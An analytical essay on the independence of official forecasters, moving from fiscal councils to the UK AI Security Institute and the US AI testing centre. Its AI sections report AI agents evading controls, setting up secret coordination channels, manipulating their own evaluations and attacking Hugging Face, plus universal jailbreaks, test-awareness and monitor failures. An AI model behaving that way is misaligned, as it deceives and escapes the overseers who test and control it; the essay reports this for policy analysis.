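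Bias may also have moved to forecasts that receive less scrutiny. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased* (2020) found a pessimistic bias in official growth forecasts made under the reformed EU rules. Yet Larch, Malzubris and Busse, in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, complain that EU surveillance still concentrates on the year ahead and that medium-term plans in several countries are "moving targets built on faith". If both are right, governments have become cautious in the forecasts that the EU checks most closely but remain optimistic in the rest.

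From 2000, Chile's government had to aim for a budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export. Two panels of experts, not officials, made the judgements behind the adjustment. Frankel credits this arrangement with keeping Chile's forecasts free of optimism. Budget outcomes beat the one-year forecasts by an average of 1.4% of GDP between 1977 and 2009, but the panels did not exist for most of that period, so Chilean officials may already have been cautious.

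A council can also be legally independent and still lack what it needs. Spain's fiscal authority told the Commission that in 2024 the government had withheld some information and supplied other information late or in too little detail. As a result, the authority could assess only the first years of a seven-year budget plan. It hires mostly from the civil service, and the finance ministry approves its posts.

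### Britain moves its forecasters out

Britain went furthest in separating its official forecast from its finance ministry. In May 2010 the new Chancellor, George Osborne, moved the forecast from the Treasury to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). He said that over the previous decade the Treasury's forecasts of the deficit three years ahead had been wrong by £40 billion on average, and almost always too optimistic. Frankel similarly estimates an optimistic bias of about 3% of GDP at that horizon.

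This does not necessarily contradict Jonung and Larch's favourable assessment of the Treasury, because they looked at growth one year ahead and their data stopped before the crisis. Under Gordon Brown, Chancellor from 1997 to 2007, the Treasury deliberately used a cautious assumption about trend growth and still overestimated tax revenue. A forecaster can be careful about growth, which everybody watches, but too optimistic about revenue, which determines the deficit.

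The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 established the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in law and gave it complete discretion over its methods and a right to government information. The Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. The Treasury still funds the OBR, whose staff are civil servants.

The OBR's forecasts have not been obviously more accurate than the Treasury's. In June 2010 the OBR expected the deficit to fall to 3.5% of GDP in 2013–14 and 1.1% in 2015–16, but the actual figures were more than 5% and about 4%. For years it also wrongly expected productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, to return to roughly its old rate of growth. But in March 2021 it overestimated the next year's borrowing by more than £80 billion. Average errors are hard to compare fairly because the Treasury's record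 ends with a banking collapse and the OBR's includes a pandemic.

Pressure from ministers is unlikely to be the main cause of the productivity error, as with the focus on influenza before Covid-19. The error looks more like bias than the others do because it was optimistic and persistent, but the Bank of England and many private economists made it too.

The law also makes forecasts more optimistic. The OBR must base its forecast on the government's stated policies and may not consider alternatives. For more than a decade, chancellors announced that fuel duty would rise in future years and then froze it, so the forecasts included revenue that few people expected. Frankel describes the same trick in the United States, where politicians gave tax cuts false expiry dates so that the Congressional Budget Office would have to forecast a smaller loss of revenue.

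Ministers can also bypass the forecaster. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered one. The lack of a forecast alarmed investors. The pound fell, government borrowing costs jumped, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. A 2024 law now lets the OBR publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces very large measures without asking for one.

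In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, which reduced expected tax revenue shortly before Chancellor Rachel Reeves's Budget. On Budget day, 26 November, the OBR's report became accessible online before she started her speech. Two days later the OBR published a timeline of the forecasts it had sent her, which showed that by the end of October it had expected her to meet her main borrowing target even without new tax rises. The opposition accused her of exaggerating the problem in public, which she denied.

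Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December after an internal investigation found that the early release was the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history. The stated reason was the security failure, and there is no good evidence that ministers removed him for his forecasts. The timeline suggests that the OBR was still willing to contradict a Chancellor. But Hughes left during a public argument about what the OBR had told her, and his successors may be slower to publish such a letter. The committee's veto over dismissal did not protect him from having to resign over an operational mistake.

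### Finland keeps them in the ministry

Finland tried to protect its forecasters while keeping them inside the finance ministry. The ministry produces the economic forecasts behind the budget and no outside body endorses them, an arrangement the European Commission has called unique in the EU. In February 2015 Parliament added a section on the ministry's forecasting to the law that applies the EU's budget treaty in Finland (Suomen säädöskokoelma, *Laki talous- ja rahaliiton vakaudesta, yhteensovittamisesta sekä ohjauksesta ja hallinnasta tehdyn sopimuksen*, 2015). The section makes the head of the forecasting department, a career official, responsible for the forecasts.

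The law addresses a weakness that the National Audit Office of Finland described in an audit. The auditors found nothing that had compromised the forecasters' independence, and the ministry's experts considered themselves independent. But the department had no special status, so nothing guaranteed that it would stay independent if the people or circumstances changed.

The National Audit Office of Finland checks the ministry's forecasts from outside the government. Its *Description of methods and evidence* (2020) states that the office is affiliated with Parliament and provided for in the constitution. According to the European Commission, the ministry must correct any significant bias the office reports. About six people do this work, on roughly €1 million a year. One of their assessments tested forecasts for 1976 to 2016, a period long enough to detect even a fairly small bias. It also examined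 whether the errors were random, since a forecaster who repeats last year's mistake is ignoring available evidence.

Surprisingly, Rolf Strauch and colleagues, whose work Frankel summarises, found that Finland tended to overestimate its deficits in the years after 1991. The forecasters were then fully inside the ministry and the 2015 section did not exist, so legal protection can't explain their caution. The law may still matter if a future finance minister wants rosier figures.

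A draft Finnish government proposal would divide oversight of public finances differently between the audit office and the Economic Policy Council, a panel of economists. In its *Statement on the draft government proposal on the management of public finances*, the Network of EU IFIs, a group of the EU's fiscal councils, considered the panel "effectively independent" but warned that the panel's financial, organisational and staffing ties to the finance ministry could weaken oversight. A ministry that produces its own forecasts needs a checker with as few such ties as possible.

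### Dangers without a yearly score

The budget studies show that forecasts can lean towards a sponsor's wishes, and that outside checks probably help. These findings are harder to apply to pandemics or new technologies, because there are so few outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Suppose a danger has a true chance of 3% a year, the figure British officials gave for pandemic influenza, and a unit reports 1% to please its minister. The chance of 20 years without the event is 54% at the true rate and 82% at the reported rate, so 20 years without it would do little to show which figure was right. If the disaster happened in the fifth year, the unit could still say that it had never ruled it out.

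Pooling helps here too. With 20 unrelated dangers of this kind, a unit that gave each a 1% chance a year would expect four events in 20 years, when the true expectation is 12, a difference that would be hard to miss. Few scanning units publish enough probabilities for anyone to make this comparison, and a wholly new danger may have no past cases from which to estimate its true chance.

Frankel found that budget forecasts are more optimistic at three years than at one, even though forecasters know their forecasts will be checked against results. Optimism could be worse for dangers 20 years away. The monopoly on information that Beetsma and colleagues describe is also stronger where evidence is secret, because outside experts can't produce a rival estimate from the same material. But a unit whose budget depends on public alarm has reason to overstate dangers instead.

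A unit could build a record by forecasting smaller events that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether a disease will reach a given country. Outsiders could then judge its staff's skill and compare them with independent forecasters. The record would be a weaker test of candour. In Frankel and Schreger's data, euro membership alone made no clear difference to optimism, and the large distortions appeared among governments that had already broken the deficit limit. A unit could likewise be honest in its routine forecasts and soften only the one that would embarrass its minister.

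## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. Foresight staff mostly describe the future in words, but the institute publishes numerical test results, so outsiders can check some of its work. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and tests them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escaping human control.

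Rishi Sunak's government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, first as a taskforce and then, from the Bletchley Park AI summit that November, as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* conceded that some of the dangers were contentious, and quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, who wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Officials wanted the institute to supply evidence, not to regulate. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It also says its grants for outside research total more than £15 million.

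### Ministers, companies and the White House

Ministers control the institute's money, posts and remit. It is part of a government department staffed by civil servants, and no law sets out its duties or guarantees its existence. It started in the science department, but the government reorganised its ministries in 2026. By September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, held roles in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the science department.

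The institute's leaders are close to prime ministers. Henry de Zoete, its director, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and in 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became Keir Starmer's AI adviser. A prime minister is likely to hear a warning from such people, but they may find it harder than outsiders would to embarrass the person they advise.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the change as part of a shift towards business and American policy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the closer ties with defence, because it considers frontier models a security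 risk in themselves. Kyle wrote to assure a committee chair that the danger might also come "from the models themselves", so the institute could go on studying loss of control. This was a mild example of a sponsor choosing what a unit studies, and Kyle did it openly.

Companies have power over the institute because they control its access to their models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't legally compel a company to share a model, so it tests what companies choose to give it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But if the institute publishes a harsh result about one model, it may worry that the company won't share the next one.

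The companies are also possible employers. They pay more than the civil service, and some of the institute's senior staff, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised a related worry in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser who had helped to set up the institute, had taken a global lobbying job at the AI company Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The case concerns ARIA, not the institute, but it shows that only a small group of people moves between government and the companies.

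Events in 2026 showed that the institute's access to new models also depends on the American government. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Anthropic did not give it a newer model, Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". On 22 September both companies released further models, which Kelly (2026) counted as the institute's second setback in a month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

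The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, asking Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, about a report that Anthropic had withheld its model. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House soon dropped its request, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The reason for the reversal is not public, but the British government could press the institute's case with the White House, which an independent testing charity would have found much harder.

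### Test results and how plainly it states them

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of testing. Models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute also found a "universal jailbreak", a general way to get round a model's safety rules, for every system it tested.

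The government's announcement of this report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was much more cheerful. In it, the government emphasised that the time the institute's testers needed to find such a jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. It said "huge strides" were being made, but also admitted that every system remained vulnerable. This is ordinary political presentation and not suppression, since anyone could read the report. The government also said the report was not meant to recommend policies, so the institute could describe the danger bluntly without having to comment on ministers' response.

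Ministers acted on the institute's next major finding within days. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of work that had needed rare expertise. Their letter was addressed to the possible victims of AI-assisted attacks, and acting on the warning in this way required very little of the government.

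In May the institute published an estimate of how fast this ability was growing. Its testers measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it, then find the longest tasks that a model can reliably complete. In the Trends Report they had estimated that this length doubled about every eight months. They now found that it had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of even that trend. If models can manage one-hour tasks today, in a year they would manage tasks of 2.8 hours at the older rate and 5.3 hours at the newer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The latest models were much quicker.

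Scanning units seldom publish short-range, checkable estimates like this one. The institute publicly revised it in the alarming direction within half a year, so it was evidently not trying to reassure anyone. A single revision is not enough to tell whether the institute's estimates have a lasting bias.

The institute was slower to publish results about particular companies. In 2024 it published detailed findings on five models but identified them only by the names of colours, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. By 2026 it was naming models such as Mythos. It does not appear to have advised publicly against the release of any model, and outsiders can't tell whether it ever did so in private. Secrecy is often justified, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But if a company released a model despite a serious private warning, the institute would have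 no legal duty to tell the public.

### An accident of its own

In the summer of 2026 the institute also made an embarrassing disclosure about itself when it, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things their operators never intended. Narayan told Parliament about these incidents on 7 September.

Narayan (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents had, between them, evaded technical controls, reached real systems they should not have touched, set up secret channels to coordinate with one another, and tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. He does not specify which of these the institute's agent did, but says the institute had deliberately given it internet access. After detecting the incident, the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, and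 published the results. It is now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests as they run.

The minister stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that existing good practice "would have almost certainly prevented" them. Though meant to reassure, this implies that the government's own AI experts had not followed good practice, some of which came from another government body, the National Cyber Security Centre. An institute that wanted to protect its minister could have called the affair a technical fault or kept it internal. Publishing it is good evidence of candour, although three organisations were making similar admissions that summer, and the institute would have looked worse if somebody else had revealed its accident later.

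### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's director of research, warned Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The end point of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves with no human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

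The German commentary site ai-monitor summarised the evidence in the four-page letter point by point in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). According to its summary, models lead 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's researchers each direct nearly six working days' worth of AI labour per day. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

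The figures on oversight are less favourable to the companies. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of their work, and people look at about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of the time that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. When it monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated over five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

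The directors were more cautious about the overall implications. Their central judgement, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" and says that on the current course AI capabilities "could" outrun the ability to oversee and control them, with "potentially" significant consequences for harm. They gave no probability or date, so nobody will be able to score this judgement as they can the institute's cyber estimates. They were blunter about existing safety techniques, saying "there is no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate in much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This warning is the most useful to a prime minister because it is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

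Kent would probably have counted the letter as a warning, because it has one subject and is explicit. But its main worry was not new to the government. On 7 September Narayan had told Parliament that there could be a significant risk to the public if AI capabilities were to "advance faster than the techniques to secure, control, or reliably direct them". The directors went a little further, saying they believed AI could outpace those techniques on the current course. On 18 November a committee of MPs had stated outright that "frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks".

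### Who asked for it

Britain's Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, "which briefed him on the growing risks". It does not say that he asked them to write it, nor that they sent it unprompted. The order of events gives some help:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 28 November | Burnham talks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a third leading AI company |
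| Sunday 29 November | Date on the institute's letter |
| Monday 30 November, 15:14 | Downing Street publishes Burnham's call for humans to keep control of AI |
| 15:24 | Downing Street publishes the letter |
| 19:49 | Downing Street publishes Burnham's own letter on AI to the Liaison Committee |

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Burnham read the committee the directors' central judgement almost word for word. The AI Security Institute had a companion piece ready for the same day, *Technical primer*, which explains how AI builds AI and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. The Sunday letter, the primer and the Prime Minister's statement are unlikely to have coincided by chance. The institute and Downing Street almost certainly coordinated the release, and the letter was probably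 written for Monday's hearing, whoever first suggested it.

That would affect what the letter can prove, but it would not make the letter dishonest. Burnham's office says he had been talking to the institute in the preceding days, and a prime minister should consult his experts before speaking on a technical subject.

### The warning suited the Prime Minister

Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that by 11 October ministers were already preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The letter gave him expert support for all of this. It became public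 one day after its date, far sooner than the ecosystem assessment or the report on Exercise Alice, so the British government can evidently publish a warning quickly when it wants people to read it.

The institute gained from the letter too. Burnham gave it the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. The latest Budget had also put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this the institute will get. But an AI institute is unlikely to lose from a prime minister's worry about AI, so it has some reason to exaggerate.

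The letter's heavy hedging suggests that the directors were not exaggerating. An earlier report also suggests that they did not simply write what Burnham wanted. On 21 May 2026, two months before he took office, the AI Security Institute posted a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee and how today's oversight might break down. The prime minister at the time was showing much less interest in new rules for AI.

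Evidence that the institute is willing to say something unwelcome has to come from its statements about government policy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Early plans for the bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark still spoke of the government's ambition to legislate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When another MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should handle most systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In 2026 Ritchie still had to remind Labour of its manifesto promise, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

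The institute published increasingly grave results while ministers let the bill stall, but it does not seem to have objected in public. Its staff are civil servants, who may not campaign against government policy, though others have used its findings to do so. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a debate in which a peer challenged the government's approach by quoting the institute's warning that AI could in the worst case bring "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The institute had published that warning without softening it, so it had not censored itself about the danger.

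Some facts in the letter also suggest that regulating AI at the point of use is inadequate. Companies run their strongest models internally for months, and use them to build the next ones, before any customer can buy them. A rule that applies when a hospital or bank uses a product does not cover this internal use. ai-monitor concluded that laws which begin at release come structurally too late. Neither Self nor the Straits Times reports that de Zoete and Burnikell drew this conclusion or asked for a British law. The directors seem to have supplied the premises of an argument against existing policy and left readers to draw the conclusion.

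They were braver towards the companies. The letter came seven weeks after the institute had regained its early access, and it includes unflattering test results for one of OpenAI's newest models and figures showing that Anthropic checks little of its own agents' work. Either company could respond by sharing less. On this evidence, dependence on access has not silenced the institute, although much of the material about the companies came from the companies themselves.

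### A meeting that took three months

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs are away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for a reply by 15 September.

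There may be an innocent explanation. The institute had an interim director in May and a permanent one by September, its ministry was changing, and it had an accident of its own to investigate. But MPs could not question the institute during a summer when AI agents, including its own, were misbehaving. Narayan's statement on those incidents is dated the same day as Byrne's letter.

The institute gave evidence on 13 October, alongside senior government officials, on the last of three panels. The first panel heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about the safety concerns that led them to leave, and the second from representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

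Under long-standing government guidance called the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants who appear before parliamentary committees speak on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. So MPs who question the institute can learn what it has found, but they can't properly ask its director whether he thinks the minister's policy is adequate. The chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, by contrast, can answer for that office without speaking on a minister's behalf.

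Narayan was as careful as his officials when MPs asked about legislation. On 4 September, Onwurah asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

### A regulator, an adviser, or both

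*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee 11 days before the letter, called the institute's work invaluable and listed ten gaps in the law around it. The MPs found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute gets access to models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anything happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They wanted powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models in internal use, mandatory reporting of incidents, a power to stop a deployment, and better protection for whistleblowers.

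The committee wants a regulator separate from the institute to hold such powers. The split makes sense because companies will show unreleased models more readily to scientists who can't fine them, and a body that had helped a company fix its safeguards would find it awkward to prosecute the company when those safeguards failed. The EEA drew a similar lesson from mad cow disease. The MPs also insisted that government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The institute would remain the source of evidence.

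Calls for "statutory footing" combine two separate changes. One is a law compelling companies to share their models, so that the institute would no longer depend on their goodwill. This would address the committee's second gap, powers of access, but a minister could still shut the institute down. The other is a law guaranteeing the institute's existence and its right to publish. That would protect it from ministers, as the arm's-length body in Labour's early plans was mainly meant to do, but would not oblige companies to share anything.

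The government's case for an adviser without powers rests partly on the institute's record. Narayan told MPs that the government was building "deep capability in Government" through the institute, alongside a wider industry of private AI testers and robust regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave the Lords much the same answer in October 2025 when they asked about binding powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Existing regulators know hospitals and banks better than an AI laboratory does. The institute got early access to several of the world's strongest models without a law requiring it. It also works with intelligence and cyber officials, and its findings on Mythos reached ministers quickly.

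That access was the best argument for the voluntary system until September 2026, when its interruption weakened the argument. But the interruption also shows the limits of a legal requirement. If Parliament had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking it not to, the company, which is based in San Francisco, could not have satisfied both governments and might have kept the model out of Britain. The MPs accept that most developers of advanced models are outside the country's jurisdiction.

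The case for protecting the institute from ministers is harder to answer, and ministers have said little about it. They have argued that the institute needs no regulatory powers, but a right to publish is not a regulatory power. With that right, the institute could stay inside government, keep its contacts with the intelligence agencies, and still report when a company overruled it or a minister ignored it. Burnham published the institute's warning on the day he wanted to give the same warning himself, but a later prime minister who has promised voters growth from AI could withhold a similar letter.

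Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a different way to reduce the institute's reliance on early access, which is to have it support Britain's private testing industry and help establish requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. In 2025 the government estimated that, given suitable support, the annual value of this industry could reach almost £20 billion by 2030. This role would make the institute useful even if companies shut it out again. But its staff would also have an industry to promote, and they might hesitate to announce that the industry's tests do not work.

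A law like the 2011 one behind the Office for Budget Responsibility would protect the institute's freedom to publish better than its access to information. The Office's right to information works because British departments hold the figures it needs, but American companies hold most of what the institute needs.

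## The US government's AI testing centre

President Joe Biden's administration founded the US government's testing centre in November 2023, the same month that Britain's institute started. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. No law establishes it or requires companies to share their models with it, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Britain's institute has similar limits, and most of the models it tests come from American companies. In late 2024 the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results together.

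Under President Trump, the centre has been renamed twice and has changed leaders several times, and White House officials have reportedly stopped it from publishing some of its findings. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from anonymous officials, so the evidence is weaker than in the British case.

### Names and directors

The centre nearly disappeared in early 2025. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) reported that the new administration was expected to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, starting with those still on probation, who included most of the centre's staff because it was so new. The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving. By March the centre had escaped the cuts, which Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE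 scrutiny* (2025) attributed to resistance in Congress, general support from the technology industry, and the staff's technical skills. This leaves the centre in an awkward position, because it tests the products of companies whose support helped it survive.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But its official tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The British agriculture ministry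 had a similar dual role during the mad cow crisis.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. The department announced Fall's appointment publicly, but on Burns's removal an official thanked him and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, says the White House removed Burns partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction. Nobody in government has confirmed that motive on the record. The department could reasonably have cited the fact that Burns would be judging his former employer's models, but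 it did not.

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, and an unnamed department official said the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still did not have one in early November.

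The second renaming was mostly a change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two unnamed sources had told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models as it always had.

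### What it published before June 2026

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". That September, the centre reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost, security and adoption as areas where they lagged behind American models. The centre also warned that the models' censorship and weak security might put developers, consumers and national security at risk.

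The centre published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the model was the strongest Chinese one the centre had tested but was about eight months behind the best American models. To compare models, the centre combines results from many tests into one scale, using a method similar to one that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-scoring model solves it half the time, the higher-scoring one should solve it in ten attempts out of eleven.

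These reports were technically useful, and the second could have embarrassed anyone who thought China was years behind. But they are weak evidence of willingness to warn, because the administration had asked for them and they mostly found fault with a rival country's products. A harsh report on an American model would be stronger evidence. The last assessment devoted to an American model in NIST's list of the centre's output is the joint one with Britain from late 2024. The list later includes a notice about collaborating with American developers, but no report on what any one of their models could do. If the list is complete, the centre stopped publishing such assessments about a year and a half before it was reportedly told to.

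The centre was still testing models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach without guardrails. Later that month the department removed the agreements' details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

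### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It followed growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

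The order assigns the testing of cyber abilities to other agencies. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" (quoted in Budd, 2026). A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. On that description, a company could hand over its model for testing and learn only what the NSA chose to share about the result.

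The NSA knows far more about hacking than a small office at NIST does, and has the secure computers for the work. CISA is a stranger choice, because the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law institute in New York. NIST's centre was already working with the intelligence agencies. It had led a taskforce on testing AI for national security since 2024, with members from the NSA and the defence, energy and homeland security departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Some officials complained anonymously that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

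### The reported halt

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The sources said that Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. They expected the centre to go on testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied any of this to the Journal, but said that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

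By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is too strong. NIST has published at least five things from the centre since the reported halt:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the British institute |
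| After 14 August | Assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model |
| October | Guidance on incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance |

The halt therefore either ended within about five weeks or never covered Chinese models. The centre has published no assessment devoted to an American model, though it still uses American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

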